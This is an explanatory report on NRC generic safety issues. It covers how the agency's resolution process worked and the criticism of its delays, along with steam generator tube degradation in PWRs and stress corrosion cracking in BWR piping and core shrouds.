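3. Resolution: the staff studied the issue, compared the costs and benefits of possible solutions and proposed one. The senior managers' committee, the advisory committee and the Commission reviewed it as needed.
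4. Imposition: licensees scheduled any changes required by a new rule or requested in other NRC documents.
5. Implementation: licensees made the changes and certified that they had done so.
6. Verification: NRC inspectors checked the work.

The NRC says the third step took several months to a few years. It wanted licensees to complete the changes within two refuelling outages, and in no more than three years.

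An issue counted as "resolved" at the end of the third step, after a decision to repair a defect but before any licensee had made repairs. It also counted as resolved if the NRC documented a decision that no change was necessary.

### Screening replaces ranking

In 1999 the NRC stopped ranking new issues and began screening them. A panel now decided whether an issue belonged in the programme, should go to another programme or needed no further work, instead of placing it in one of four bands. The panel still considered risk and cost, with numerical thresholds to guide it. In a letter from the NRC, the advisory committee expected the new process to be effective once the staff had adjusted it after a trial.

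The 1999 process had eight stages. Revisions announced in 2007 narrowed the programme. The NRC excluded issues that needed long research to establish their risk, and referred issues, "particularly high-risk issues", to other programmes or the industry if they could handle them. The programme's work on an issue would end when the staff had identified a rule or other remedy, and the office that regulated the plants would make sure the remedy was carried out.

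In 2012 the head of that office asked an internal team to review the programme again. The team judged it "fundamentally solid" but recommended three stages: screening, assessment and implementation by the regulatory office. It also recommended that a problem become a formal generic issue only after assessment, rather than after screening as before. The NRC adopted these changes in January 2015.

The old ranks still have a legal use. A company seeking approval for a new reactor design must propose solutions to the relevant unresolved safety issues and to issues ranked HIGH or MEDIUM. The NRC treats any newer issue that passes screening and assessment as equivalent to HIGH.

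### The critics' charge of delay

The NRC claims that its staff resolved the generic issues with significant potential risk "in a timely manner". The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accuses it of decades of delay in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996). The group counted 76 high-priority improvements that licensees had not yet made, at 62 or more plants, although the NRC had resolved some of the issues as early as 1978. Licensees said they had completed another 389, but the NRC had not verified them. According to the group, an issue could take nearly twenty years to go from identification to verification.

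The group also found that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority issues since 1984 without imposing any requirement. According to an NRC document that the group quotes, only about half of the HIGH issues led to regulatory action. The agency concluded that it had spent too much effort on issues that led to no action, while the critics concluded that it was dismissing real dangers. The figure alone doesn't show who is right, because a cautious ranking method should produce many false alarms, but a regulator reluctant to burden the industry would also close many issues without action.

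The diesel generators show why the two sides disagree. The NRC identified their reliability as a generic issue in the 1970s and planned to resolve it by January 1985. In March 1990 a truck accident cut off outside power at the Vogtle plant in Georgia while one of a reactor's two emergency diesels was out of service for repair. The other failed to supply power for 36 minutes, and the reactor coolant warmed by 46 °F (26 °C). The NRC closed the issue in June 1993 and lists the result as a "new regulatory product", while the Project on Government Oversight calls it a closure with no new requirements. Both descriptions are fair, because the NRC revised a guide but added no requirements. Its staff thought licensees' existing commitments to monitor and maintain the diesels were enough. The critics had reason to doubt this, since a senior Vogtle official had given the NRC false information about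 diesel tests after the accident.

Some of the group's comparisons are weaker. It asks why the NRC takes years when Part 21 allows companies only 60 days, but that deadline is for evaluating a suspected defect, not for fixing it at a hundred reactors. Its figures on unfinished work are more convincing. An unverified repair may be sound, but an improvement still missing years after the NRC asked for it has missed the agency's three-year target.

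The delays continued after the NRC replaced ranking with screening. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Dashbored*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2018) used the NRC's online status display to report that fewer than half of the affected reactors had made the fixes for Issue 191, on clogged sump strainers, more than twenty years after the NRC identified it. For GI-204, on flooding from failed dams, the share was 13.1 per cent after six years. These figures measure completed work, not the remaining risk, which temporary measures or partial repairs can lower before a plant counts as complete.

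### What an empty list means

The NRC now reports no open generic issues. Its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* to Congress for April to September 2025 states that "there were no generic issues during this reporting period". Its *Generic Issues in Regulatory Office Implementation* still listed none on 27 August 2026.

One reason is that licensees and the NRC finished old work. Individual reactors also rate well. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of the 95 reactors under NRC oversight reached the top performance category in 2025, and that the other five had only one or two items of low safety significance to resolve. But these ratings measure how well each licensee runs its plant, so they would not reveal a mistaken assumption that every licensee shares.

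The rest of the explanation is that the list omits problems still being screened or assessed, as well as those that the programme's criteria exclude. An appendix to NUREG-0933 records concerns that the NRC handled by information notice or generic letter instead. In 2025, while the list was empty, the NRC sent licensees a notice on a matter that is generic in the ordinary sense, the lessons from their use of an industry code for repairing and replacing components.

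In May 2025 the NRC also made it easier to close small matters one plant at a time by widening a procedure for setting aside questions of very low safety significance. The procedure had covered questions that were not clearly within a plant's licensing basis, and it now also covers cases where it is unclear whether a plant has met a requirement. This saves effort, but if the same question arises at forty plants, inspectors could set it aside at each one without anyone adding up the combined risk, which the old fleet totals were meant to show.

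Outsiders could better judge the empty list if they could easily see which problems the NRC had considered and rejected. The agency built its online status display partly to show this, and the semiannual report still refers readers to it. But the NRC's alphabetical list, *Public Dashboards*, has no entry for generic issues.

A safety problem can remain even when its issue is no longer on the list. The NRC resolved its first issue on sump strainers in 1985 without requiring changes at existing plants. In 1996 it opened Issue 191 on the same danger. Plants had run for those eleven years with strainers that debris might block.

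## Steam generator tube degradation

Steam generator tubes, like sump strainers, became a generic issue again after the NRC had resolved earlier issues with them. The agency closed its first three issues on tube damage in 1988 and opened another in 1992. By then many tubes were cracking in a way the old repair limit did not suit.

### A heat exchanger and a barrier

Each steam generator in a PWR holds 3,000 to 16,000 tubes, each about three-quarters of an inch (19 mm) across, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues*. The tube walls are little more than a millimetre thick so that heat passes through them easily. They make up more than half the surface area of the boundary that contains the high-pressure coolant, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' 2001 review, *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria*.

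A ruptured steam generator tube can let coolant escape the containment, whereas leaks from most other parts of the reactor coolant boundary stay inside it. The coolant flows into the steam side of the generator, where the pressure is lower, and into steam pipes that lead out through the containment wall. Relief valves on those pipes can release it into the open air. Because this water never reaches the containment sump, the emergency pumps cannot reuse it and may eventually empty their storage tank. Operators therefore have to isolate the damaged generator and lower the reactor's pressure quickly. If they fail and the core melts, radioactive material can bypass the containment by the same route. The committee noted that such accidents dominate the estimated risk at some plants, although they are not especially frequent.

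### How each cure exposed another problem

The first tubes were stainless steel, and chloride that leaked into the water on the steam side cracked them. Designers changed to Alloy 600, which is about 75 per cent nickel, 15 per cent chromium and 10 per cent iron. In the early to mid-1970s, all but one of the US PWRs had mill-annealed Alloy 600 tubes. The manufacturer heated these tubes to between 925 and 1,050 °C and let them cool with little control, so their resistance to corrosion varied.

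Operators copied their water treatment from fossil-fuelled power stations. They added phosphate to control acidity on the steam side, but it produced sludge and ate away the outside of the tubes, damage known as wastage. They then switched to ammonia or similar chemicals that leave no solids. This almost ended wastage, but the phosphate had also limited swings in the water's acidity. Without it, impurities did more harm in the narrow gaps where the tubes passed through their support plates. Impurities there could reach 20,000 times their concentration in the surrounding water.

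The support plates were carbon steel, which corrodes easily, and the committee called this a "remarkable choice". Corrosion products filled the gaps and squeezed the tubes, which engineers called denting. This added to the tensile stress on the tubes, and stress corrosion cracking followed. Cracks formed on the outside of tubes in the gaps, and on the inside at tight bends and other highly stressed places. (The same alloy later cracked in the nozzles of reactor vessel heads.)

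The committee's report gives a formula for the time *t* before a crack starts:

1/t = M σ⁴ e^(−Q/RT)

M depends on the metal, σ is the tensile stress, T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and Q is an activation energy of 45 to 70 kilocalories per mole. Doubling the stress cuts the time before a crack starts to one-sixteenth. If Q is 50 kilocalories per mole, raising the temperature from 320 to 330 °C roughly halves that time. Plants with the same tubes can therefore develop their first cracks many years apart.

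### Inspection, plugging and sleeving

While a reactor is shut down, technicians pass a probe containing a coil through the tubes. The coil induces electric currents, called eddy currents, in the metal. A flaw disturbs the currents and changes the probe's voltage signal.

The technical specifications typically require a repair if a flaw extends through more than 40 per cent of the tube wall. Engineers set this limit when wastage was the main concern and assumed that the wall thinned evenly. A tube within the limit should withstand three times the normal pressure difference across its wall and 1.4 times the difference in an accident. The limit also allows for measurement error and for flaw growth before the next inspection.

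The usual repair is to plug both ends of the damaged tube. This takes the tube out of service, so the generator transfers less heat, and a generator with too many plugged tubes needs replacing. Workers can instead install a sleeve, a shorter tube, inside the damaged part and keep the tube in use. Nuclear Engineering International reported that companies repaired 8,546 tubes in 1999 at 238 plants in an industry database, most of them made of mill-annealed Alloy 600.

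The probe detects most cracks deeper than about 20 per cent of the wall, but it measures their depth poorly. Cracks of the same depth can give quite different voltages. This made the 40 per cent limit hard to apply once cracking replaced wastage as the main problem.

### Ginna and the first generic issues

The committee listed 11 tube ruptures from 1975 to 2000, including one in Belgium and one in Japan. The nine in the United States were:

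| Plant | Year | Leak rate (gallons per minute) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Beach 1 | 1975 | 125 | Wastage |
| Surry 2 | 1976 | 330 | Cracking from the inside at a bend |
| Prairie Island 1 | 1979 | 390 | Loose parts |
| Ginna | 1982 | 760 | Loose parts and tube wear |
| Fort Calhoun | 1984 | 112 | Cracking from the outside |
| North Anna 1 | 1987 | 637 | Metal fatigue at a bend |
| McGuire 1 | 1989 | 500 | Cracking from the outside |
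| Palo Verde 2 | 1993 | 240 | Cracking from the outside |
| Indian Point 2 | 2000 | 150 | Cracking from the inside at a bend |

The largest leak, about 2,900 litres a minute, occurred at Ginna in New York on 25 January 1982. *Travel to Rochester, New York* (Dodd, 1982), a trip report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described substantial debris in the steam generator, including a plate half an inch thick and more than six inches long. The NRC traced the damage to a probable mistake in a 1975 repair, when workers left behind a piece of a metal ring they had cut up to remove. According to the NRC, licensees inspected the steam side of only a few generators with severe denting.

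Water filled the steam side of the damaged generator, entered the steam pipes and escaped through relief valves (NRC, 2013). The highest estimated doses, on and off the site, were small fractions of a year's natural background radiation, according to the NRC. The agency issued three generic letters, and licensees worked through their owners group on better ways to recover from a rupture.

The NRC was already studying tube damage under three plans it drew up in 1978: A-3 for Westinghouse generators, A-4 for Combustion Engineering and A-5 for Babcock & Wilcox. It later declared all three unresolved safety issues and combined them, because the makers' generators had many of the same problems. In a risk analysis summarized in the NRC's *Item A-3*, the staff estimated that the risk of early deaths from tube ruptures was below 10 per cent of the NRC's safety goal.

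The staff decided that such a low risk did not justify new requirements. But they thought a set of inexpensive good practices could reduce it by as much as 70 per cent, and recommended these to licensees in Generic Letter 85-02. Most licensees replied that they already followed the practices at least in part. After the North Anna rupture in 1987, the NRC issued a bulletin to ask plants to check for the same kind of fatigue. It resolved the three issues in 1988 and recorded that "requirements were established", although it had made only recommendations and requests.

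### The voltage-based criteria of 1995

In 1991 inspectors at Trojan in Oregon found widespread cracks on the outside of tubes where they passed through the support plates. Other plants with Westinghouse generators then found hundreds or thousands of similar signals. Because inspection probes could not measure the depth of these cracks accurately, licensees had to treat them all as deeper than 40 per cent of the tube wall. Some plants might therefore have had to plug so many tubes that their generators became unusable before replacements were ready.

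The industry removed damaged tubes from steam generators and burst them under pressure. According to the NRC's *Issue 163*, these cracks weakened a tube much less than uniform thinning to the same depth would have, because they were short and often broken into segments. Some segments went through the wall, yet the tube still had its required margin of strength. Tubes whose cracks gave a low voltage also tended to stay strong and leak little.

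The NRC therefore let plants judge such cracks by voltage instead of depth, first at Trojan in 1992 and then under Generic Letter 95-05 in August 1995. The criteria applied only to cracks within the support plates of certain Westinghouse generators:

- If the signal was no higher than 1 volt for a ¾-inch tube, or 2 volts for a ⅞-inch tube, the tube could stay in service.
- If the signal was above that but below an upper limit, the tube could stay only if a second, rotating probe did not confirm the crack.
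- If the signal exceeded the upper limit, the licensee had to plug or repair the tube.

Engineers derived the upper limit from the burst tests. They found the voltage at which a tube would, with 95 per cent confidence, withstand 1.4 times the pressure difference after a break in a main steam pipe, then lowered it to allow for measurement error and crack growth. Licensees also had to simulate the condition of all the tubes at the next inspection, assuming that inspectors had found only 60 per cent of the cracks, and show that the chance of any tube bursting after a steam-pipe break was below one in 100.

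### The dissent over multiple tube failures

In December 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, a member of the NRC staff, filed a differing professional opinion, the agency's formal procedure for dissent. If a main steam pipe broke outside the containment, the pressure outside the tubes would fall suddenly. He feared that many cracked tubes would then leak at once and together lose as much water as a rupture. The emergency pumps would run out of water, and the core would melt with an open path to the atmosphere.

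Hopenfeld estimated the frequency of such a core melt at one in 10,000 per reactor-year. He took one in 10,000 as the frequency of the steam-pipe break and assumed that both the massive leak and the failure to prevent core damage were certain to follow. The NRC staff assumed that breaks and stuck-open valves were more frequent, at about 19 in 10,000 per reactor-year in total. But they put the chance of a massive leak at no more than 5 per cent, and the chance that operators would fail to establish long-term cooling at one in 1,000. Multiplying these gives:

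0.0019 × 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million per reactor-year.

The dispute was therefore about what would happen after the steam-pipe break, not how often one would occur. Hopenfeld's assumptions of certainty were extreme, but the staff's low figure for operator error was also questionable, and the committee accepted it only for the rupture of a single tube.

The NRC opened Issue 163 on this concern in 1992 and ranked it HIGH in 1997. It could not find a suitable panel of its own staff that Hopenfeld would accept, so in July 2000 it asked the advisory committee to judge the dispute. A subcommittee reported in February 2001 that the voltage criteria were adequate and that plants could run with small flaws if operators managed the risk properly.

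It also supported several of Hopenfeld's criticisms. The staff did not adequately understand how the violent drop in pressure might bend tubes and enlarge cracks. Their model assumed that damage grew steadily, but small cracks grow slowly until they join, and can then grow much faster. The staff had also not shown convincingly that tubes would survive a severe accident in which the reactor stayed at high pressure.

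Later work eased some of these concerns. The staff concluded that the sudden loads would add little to the effect of the pressure difference, and tests showed that jets from one cracked tube were unlikely to cut through neighbouring tubes. The committee agreed, but it still thought the data linking voltage to leakage in ⅞-inch tubes were too poor to use. The staff continued to allow their use. The NRC concluded that Hopenfeld's main concerns were unsubstantiated and transferred the issue out of the programme in July 2007, more than 15 years after he raised it. It left the severe-accident question to separate studies.

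### Indian Point 2

The committee did not examine how well licensees carried out their inspections, but it knew of recent events that raised doubts about them. A tube had ruptured at Indian Point 2 in New York on 15 February 2000, while the reactor was at full power. The leak of about 150 gallons (570 litres) a minute was small compared with Ginna's, and the NRC found no consequences for public health.

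The tube had cracked from the inside at the top of a tight U-bend, so the voltage criteria did not cover it. The NRC attributed the crack mainly to deformation of an upper support plate, which put abnormal stress on the bend. The owner, Consolidated Edison, had missed several warnings during its 1997 inspection. Inspectors had found another crack of the same kind and signs of denting, and interference had obscured their probe signals, but the company left the cracked tubes in service.

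The NRC gave the company a "red" finding, its most serious grade, although the company had argued for "yellow" at most. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an NRC task group concluded that better tube management could have prevented the failure. The NRC itself had approved a longer interval between inspections at the plant. The advocacy group Public Citizen reported that the agency's Inspector General said the crack was already almost through the tube wall in 1997 and senior NRC engineers had not reviewed the inspection report.

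### The industry's performance-based programme

Until then, a plant's technical specifications set how many tubes the licensee had to inspect, how often, and when it had to repair them. A licensee could meet all these requirements and still have tubes that were too weak. When inspectors found a badly cracked tube, the licensee had to plug it but did not have to check whether the tube would have survived an accident in the preceding months.

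The NRC began work on a new rule but dropped it in 1997 after an analysis found it unnecessary. It then drafted a generic letter, but put that on hold in December 1997 when the industry offered its own programme, NEI 97-06, whose guidelines all PWR licensees had agreed to follow. By September 2007 every US PWR had also adopted technical specifications matching the programme, which made its main elements binding. Because licensees had applied for the changes voluntarily, the NRC did not have to justify a backfit, but the process took almost ten years.

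The specifications now require the licensee to keep the tubes strong enough and limit leakage, but let it choose much of the method. After each inspection, its engineers check whether the tubes have met the safety margins since the previous inspection, and schedule the next one early enough that the tubes should still meet them. The 40 per cent limit remains. The plant must also shut down promptly if leakage exceeds a limit, typically 150 gallons a day, compared with the 150 gallons that Indian Point 2 lost in a minute.

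Tube ruptures and shutdowns due to leaks had become much less frequent by 2009, according to the NRC. Better water chemistry and new generators contributed, but the record also improved at plants that still had cracking in mill-annealed Alloy 600 tubes. The NRC reasonably gives better inspection some of the credit. Inspections still missed some serious flaws, and in 2002 tubes at Comanche Peak 1 and Oconee 2 failed to meet the required strength in pressure tests.

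### Alloy 690 and San Onofre

According to an undated NRC account, tube damage had led licensees to replace steam generators at 39 US plants. From the early 1980s, manufacturers made tubes from Alloy 600 with an extra heat treatment, and only a small percentage of these have cracked. Most generators built after 1989 have tubes of heat-treated Alloy 690, which contains more chromium. They also have stainless steel support plates to reduce denting.

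About 73 per cent of US PWRs now have Alloy 690 tubes, and the NRC knows of no stress corrosion cracking in them. In 2021 the NRC approved longer intervals between inspections for both heat-treated alloys. More than three decades without such cracks is strong evidence that Alloy 690 resists them, although many of the replacement generators have been in service for less time.

Tubes made of a better alloy can still suffer mechanical damage. At San Onofre in California, both operating reactors had new generators with Alloy 690 tubes that had run for less than two years. In January 2012, a tube at Unit 3 leaked a small amount of coolant, and some radioactivity reached the atmosphere. The leak was far below NRC limits, but inspectors found unexpected wear in both units' generators, where tubes had vibrated and rubbed against each other. The owner, Southern California Edison, closed the plant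 permanently in 2013. One of the NRC's follow-up documents, in 2016, dealt with the rule that lets licensees make some changes without prior NRC approval.

### The tubes at Palisades

Palisades in Michigan has steam generators from 1990 with Alloy 600 tubes. The plant shut down in May 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, initially planned to dismantle it. Control of the plant's water chemistry lapsed. When Holtec decided to restart the plant, inspectors found that 1,032 of the 16,438 tubes (about 6 per cent) were degraded, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025). A later news report put the number of cracked tubes at about 1,400.

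Holtec planned to sleeve about 80 per cent of the damaged tubes and plug the rest, according to Modern Power Systems' *Nuclear plant corrosion exceeds estimates says NRC*. The sleeves are made of Alloy 690. Beaver Valley 2 in Pennsylvania has used sleeves in similar tubes for more than ten years. Holtec also returned to service about half of the 600 tubes that workers had plugged as a precaution when they installed the generators in 1990.

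Holtec began this work before the NRC had approved the use of sleeves at Palisades. The company said the agency knew, Michigan Public (2025) reported, and NRC inspectors watched some of the work in May and June 2025. The environmental group Beyond Nuclear objected that its legal challenge was still under way, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal regulators clear pathway for shuttered Michigan nuclear plant to restart*. The NRC later changed the plant's licence to allow the sleeves, but was still evaluating a petition against them in March 2026, according to Galvin's *Third Status Update on the NRC Staff Evaluation* (2026).

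The committee was mainly uncertain about how fast the remaining cracks would grow. Past growth rates might be a poor guide, because the uncontrolled chemistry and postponed maintenance could have made cracking more common. The committee wanted Holtec to allow for this when scheduling the next inspection, and advised NRC inspectors to watch closely for leaks during the first operating cycle.

Holtec had finished the tube repairs by July 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Palisades* (2026). Workers began loading fuel in late August, but one fuel assembly tipped by 30 degrees and was not recovered until October, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). Holtec then gave no restart date, though it has a contract to sell power by 1 March 2027. The reactor was still in cold shutdown at the end of November,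 so the repaired tubes had not yet been used at power.

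## Stress corrosion cracking in boiling-water reactors

Stainless steel pipes in BWRs cracked beside the welds. For years the cracks seemed to affect only small pipes, but in 1982 they turned up in the largest pipes of an American BWR, and in 1993 in the steel cylinder around a reactor core. BWR owners then formed a joint project, which writes the inspection guidelines for most components inside BWR vessels.

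### Sensitised steel and oxidising water

Most early BWR pipes were Type 304 or Type 316 stainless steel. These steels resist corrosion because they contain more than 12 per cent chromium, which forms a protective oxide film. According to the NRC's *Pipe Cracking in U.S. BWRs*, a history published in 2000, steel with more than 0.03 per cent carbon becomes sensitised when it cools slowly between 820 and 520 °C. The carbon combines with chromium along the boundaries between the metal's grains, leaving the steel next to those boundaries with less than 12 per cent chromium. Welding sensitises a narrow band on each side of the joint, and cracks can then follow the grain boundaries through the pipe wall.

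Welding also supplies the stress. The hot metal shrinks as it cools and leaves the inner surface of a large pipe under tension of 25,000 to 40,000 pounds per square inch (170 to 280 megapascals). Toward the middle of the wall the tension changes to compression, so a crack tends to slow down there and speed up again farther out.

The water provides the third condition. Radiation in the core splits water molecules, and boiling carries off much of the hydrogen that would otherwise recombine with the oxygen. This typically leaves about 200 parts per billion of dissolved oxygen. PWR operators add hydrogen to suppress the oxygen, which makes such cracking much rarer in their pipes. It still occurs, and France had to shut several PWRs because of stress corrosion in 2021 and 2022. Sulphates and chlorides from leaking condensers make BWR water even more corrosive. The NRC recommended purity limits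 in 1973, but General Electric found later in the decade that impurities could speed up cracking even within those limits.

### Changing the metal, the stress or the water

The most reliable remedy is to replace the pipe with one made of a low-carbon steel such as Type 316NG, which has too little carbon to use up the chromium. Manufacturers can also heat a welded pipe to about 1,100 °C to dissolve the chromium compounds, then cool it quickly. Even so, the NRC does not consider any stainless steel resistant to cracking where reactor water can enter a crevice.

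Other methods reduce the stress without replacing the pipe. In one, technicians heat the outside of the weld with induction coils while the inside stays cooler. The temperature difference permanently deforms the wall, leaving the inner surface in compression once the pipe cools. In another, they squeeze the pipe with a hydraulic ring about two inches from the weld. By 1990, technicians had treated 532 welds this way at 12 plants worldwide, with no reported cracking. A few induction-heated welds did crack, either because inspectors had missed existing cracks or because the shape of the joint kept the treatment from working.

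The usual repair for a cracked weld is an overlay, a band of crack-resistant weld metal around the outside of the pipe. The overlay mainly strengthens the pipe, but it also shrinks as it cools, which helps to compress the inner wall. The standard design assumes that the crack runs through the full thickness of the original wall and around the entire circumference, and still provides a safety factor of 2.77.

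Hydrogen water chemistry treats the whole system. Operators inject hydrogen into the feedwater, where it combines with the oxygen. In tests at two Swedish plants and Dresden 2 in Illinois, cutting dissolved oxygen to about 20 parts per billion could stop cracks from growing. However, the treatment also sends more radioactive nitrogen into the steam, which has raised radiation around the steam pipes by a factor of up to eight. Many plants therefore also use noble metals, which reduce the hydrogen needed by helping it combine with oxygen on the steel surface. EPRI Journal's *Intergranular stress corrosion cracking (IGSCC)* describes a version in which operators inject a platinum compound into the feedwater piping.

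### From small pipes to Nine Mile Point

The first known case was a leak in a six-inch pipe at Dresden 1 in December 1965. By September 1974 cracks had turned up at six American BWRs, all in pipes no more than eight inches across. More followed that autumn, and in 1975 federal regulators set up a study group. In July 1977 the NRC staff advised plants to use better materials and inspect more often, but judged it extremely unlikely that a crack would grow far enough to create a significant hazard.

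The next year, a connecting piece between a ten-inch pipe and the reactor vessel leaked at Duane Arnold in Iowa. The leak, about three gallons (11 litres) a minute, went on for some three days before anyone found its source. All eight such pieces had cracks around almost their whole circumference, typically 50 to 75 per cent of the way through the wall. These cracks weakened the assumption that a pipe will leak noticeably well before it breaks, called leak-before-break, because a deep crack that runs all the way round may give much less warning. The NRC still monitors leaks closely, but it does not accept leak-before-break as proof that pipes prone to this cracking are sound.

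Early in 1982, cracks appeared in the large recirculation pipes of Nine Mile Point 1 in New York. The NRC issued a bulletin asking the operators of nine BWRs to inspect similar welds at their next outage, and extended the request to 14 more reactors in March 1983. It also required ultrasonic inspectors to pass a test on cracked pipe from Nine Mile Point, in which they had to find four of five cracks without knowing where the cracks were. In August 1983 the NRC ordered inspections at five plants as soon as practical.

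The results varied widely:

| Plant | Recirculation welds inspected | Welds with cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Mile Point 1 | 62 | 53 |
| Vermont Yankee | 58 | 33 |
| Hatch 2 | 97 | 36 |
| Cooper | 108 | 20 |
| Monticello | 106 | 6 |
| Duane Arnold | 49 | 0 |

Almost a quarter of the recirculation welds inspected at 22 reactors had cracks. The NRC could not explain why cracking differed between plants. Neither carbon content nor the industry's stress index predicted cracking well, so the agency told licensees to choose which welds to inspect mainly based on where other licensees had found cracks.

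### Generic Letters 84-11 and 88-01

The NRC turned these one-off inspections into a continuing programme in April 1984 with Generic Letter 84-11, *Inspections of BWR Stainless Steel Piping*. Within about two years of their last inspection, licensees were to examine 20 per cent of the susceptible welds they had not yet checked, 20 per cent of those they had found sound, and every unrepaired cracked weld.

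A plant could run with a cracked weld if its engineers showed that the crack would stay within two-thirds of the engineering code's limits until the next inspection. The margin allowed for the possibility that the crack was up to twice as deep as inspectors had reported. With an 18-month operating cycle, a crack that extended a quarter of the way through the wall would probably need repair.

Generic Letter 88-01, NRC (1988), replaced this programme in January 1988 and settled an item in the generic issues programme, Issue 86. The staff sorted welds into seven categories by their resistance to cracking and any treatment they had received:

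| Category | Condition of the weld | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A | Resistant material | 25% every 10 years |
| B | Susceptible, stress treated within two years of start-up | 50% every 10 years |
| C | Susceptible, stress treated later | All within two refuelling cycles, then all every 10 years |
| D | Susceptible, stress not treated | All every two refuelling cycles |
| E | Cracked, with an overlay or stress treatment | 50% at the next outage, then all every two cycles |
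| F | Cracked, with inadequate or no repair | All at every refuelling outage |
| G | Susceptible, not yet inspected | All at the next outage |

The schedule gave licensees a financial reason to treat or replace their pipes, since doing so reduced later inspections. If a sample from categories A to C contained a cracked weld, the licensee had to inspect a second sample of about the same size. If that sample also contained a cracked weld, the licensee had to inspect every weld in the category.

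The staff also supplied a formula for crack growth:

da/dt = 3.59 × 10⁻⁸ × K^2.161

Here da/dt is the crack's growth rate in inches per hour, and K is the stress intensity at its tip, in thousands of pounds per square inch times the square root of an inch. Doubling K makes a crack grow about 4.5 times as fast. If K stays at 20, the crack deepens by roughly 0.3 inches (8 mm) in 18 months of operation.

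An expert group had recommended lowering the permitted leakage from unknown sources from five gallons a minute to three. The NRC staff kept the limit at five because they could not justify the change under the backfit rule, but plants had to shut down if such leakage rose by more than two gallons a minute within 24 hours.

### The record before and after the remedies

The NRC counted 64 cracking incidents at American and foreign BWRs before July 1975 and 69 in the following three and a half years. Thirteen of the later incidents, but none of the earlier ones, were in recirculation pipes at least 12 inches across. Cracks were eventually found in large pipes in at least 20 American BWRs.

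Inspectors found many more cracked welds in the early rounds of inspection after 1988 than in later ones. By 2000 the NRC knew of "very few" recent cases, though it gave no figure. By then 12 plants had replaced some or all of their recirculation pipes and 16 had adopted hydrogen water chemistry.

The decline in newly found cracks is probably real, because it came while plants were inspecting regularly with qualified staff. It is less clear how much each remedy contributed. The NRC suggests that the worst welds cracked early and received overlays, which would have reduced new discoveries even if the water chemistry had stayed the same.

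### The core shroud

The core shroud is a stainless steel cylinder, 1.5 to 2 inches (38 to 51 mm) thick, that surrounds the fuel inside the reactor vessel. It separates the water flowing down the side of the vessel from the water rising through the core, and keeps the fuel aligned so the control rods can enter. In most BWRs it also helps hold emergency water around the fuel after a pipe break.

General Electric warned plant owners in 1990 that a foreign reactor had a cracked shroud. In July 1993 Carolina Power & Light examined Brunswick 1 in North Carolina and found a crack that might extend almost all the way round an upper weld, H3. Metal samples suggested that the crack could be more than 1.4 inches (36 mm) deep, according to the NRC's *Status Report* of 1996. General Electric's analysis showed that the shroud was strong enough for another operating cycle, but Carolina Power & Light clamped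 it.

In April 1994 the BWR owners group advised plants to begin inspections with the upper welds. That spring, Commonwealth Edison found cracks all the way around a lower weld, H5, at Dresden 3 and Quad Cities 1. Plants relying on the owners' guidance would not have expected extensive cracking there.

Commonwealth Edison proposed to run both reactors for another 24 months while it prepared a repair, but the NRC accepted only 15 months of hot operation. The staff assumed that a crack was already 1.3 inches deep and grew by 0.00005 inches an hour. At that rate, the crack would be about 1.85 inches deep after 15 months and 2.2 inches deep after 24, which is more than the shroud's thickness.

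On 25 July 1994, the NRC issued Generic Letter 94-03, *Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracking of Core Shrouds in Boiling Water Reactors*. The agency asked every licensee with a core shroud to inspect it by the next refuelling outage, and to submit within 30 days a safety case for operating until the inspection. It skipped public comment because the matter was urgent. It also used the compliance exception to the backfit rule, so it did not have to compare costs with benefits.

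The NRC saw no need for immediate shutdowns, because a serious accident would require both a nearly severed shroud and the rupture of a large pipe. If an upper weld separated, operators would probably notice a mismatch between power and water flow. They might not notice a break in a lower weld, and a ruptured recirculation pipe could then tip the shroud, obstruct the control rods and let cooling water escape. By September 1995 at least nine reactors had repaired shrouds. Many repairs used tie rods that would hold the shroud together even if all its horizontal welds failed.

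### The owners' project

BWR owners formed the BWR Vessel and Internals Project in June 1994, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, manages it. EPRI and the member companies sponsor the research, according to EPRI's *BWRVIP-94, Revision 4* (2020), and all American BWR owners and most foreign ones belong. At first, an executive and an engineer jointly chaired each committee so that people who controlled budgets would hear about technical problems.

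For each component, the project produces guidance on what to inspect, when and how to inspect it, how to assess cracks, and how to repair or prevent them. It submits the main guidelines to the NRC, whose staff ask questions and issue a written safety evaluation. The project can then publish an approved edition that includes the evaluation. This process can take years. According to the NRC's *Acceptance for Referencing of BWR Vessel and Internals Project*, the owners submitted their report on the top guide, a grid that holds the upper ends of the fuel, in December 1996 and were still revising it in August 1999.

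In 1997 the American owners promised the NRC in writing that they would follow the guidelines. A company that wants to depart from a guideline must write a "deviation disposition". Libra (2008) explains in *Request for Exemption of NRC Review Fees for BWRVIP-182* that this document must give the technical reasons, the alternative measures and how long the departure will last. The company's executives must approve it, and the company must send it to the project and inform the NRC. The company needs the NRC's permission only if the departure would breach its licence or the regulations.

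### Should the owners write the guidelines?

Libra, an Exelon manager who then chaired the project, argued that it achieved results without lengthy rulemaking. Most parts inside the vessel fell outside the usual engineering code and the NRC's inspection requirements, so the agency would have had to start almost from scratch. A joint project could also compare inspections from the whole fleet. Libra was asking the NRC to keep reviewing the project's reports free of charge, so he had reason to stress its successes. But the project's early speed is documented. It submitted shroud repair criteria in August 1994 and inspection guidelines on 2 September, less than three months after it was founded.

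The objection is that companies were writing guidelines that determined their own costs, and the first shroud guidelines support it. They let a licensee stop inspecting a weld once it had found enough sound metal to hold the shroud together. The NRC staff replied that this "minimum ligament" approach was too narrow to show how much cracking there was. In April 1995 the project extended its recommended inspections of the most susceptible shrouds to every accessible part of the main horizontal welds, and the NRC accepted the new version in June.

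In response to the objection, the NRC says it assesses both the shared guidelines and what individual plants do. When the owners later sought to revise the weld inspections in Generic Letter 88-01, the NRC accepted the new schedules with modifications but rejected their method for measuring the benefit of hydrogen water chemistry. These judgements are harder for outsiders to check because the project withholds proprietary details from the public versions of its reports.

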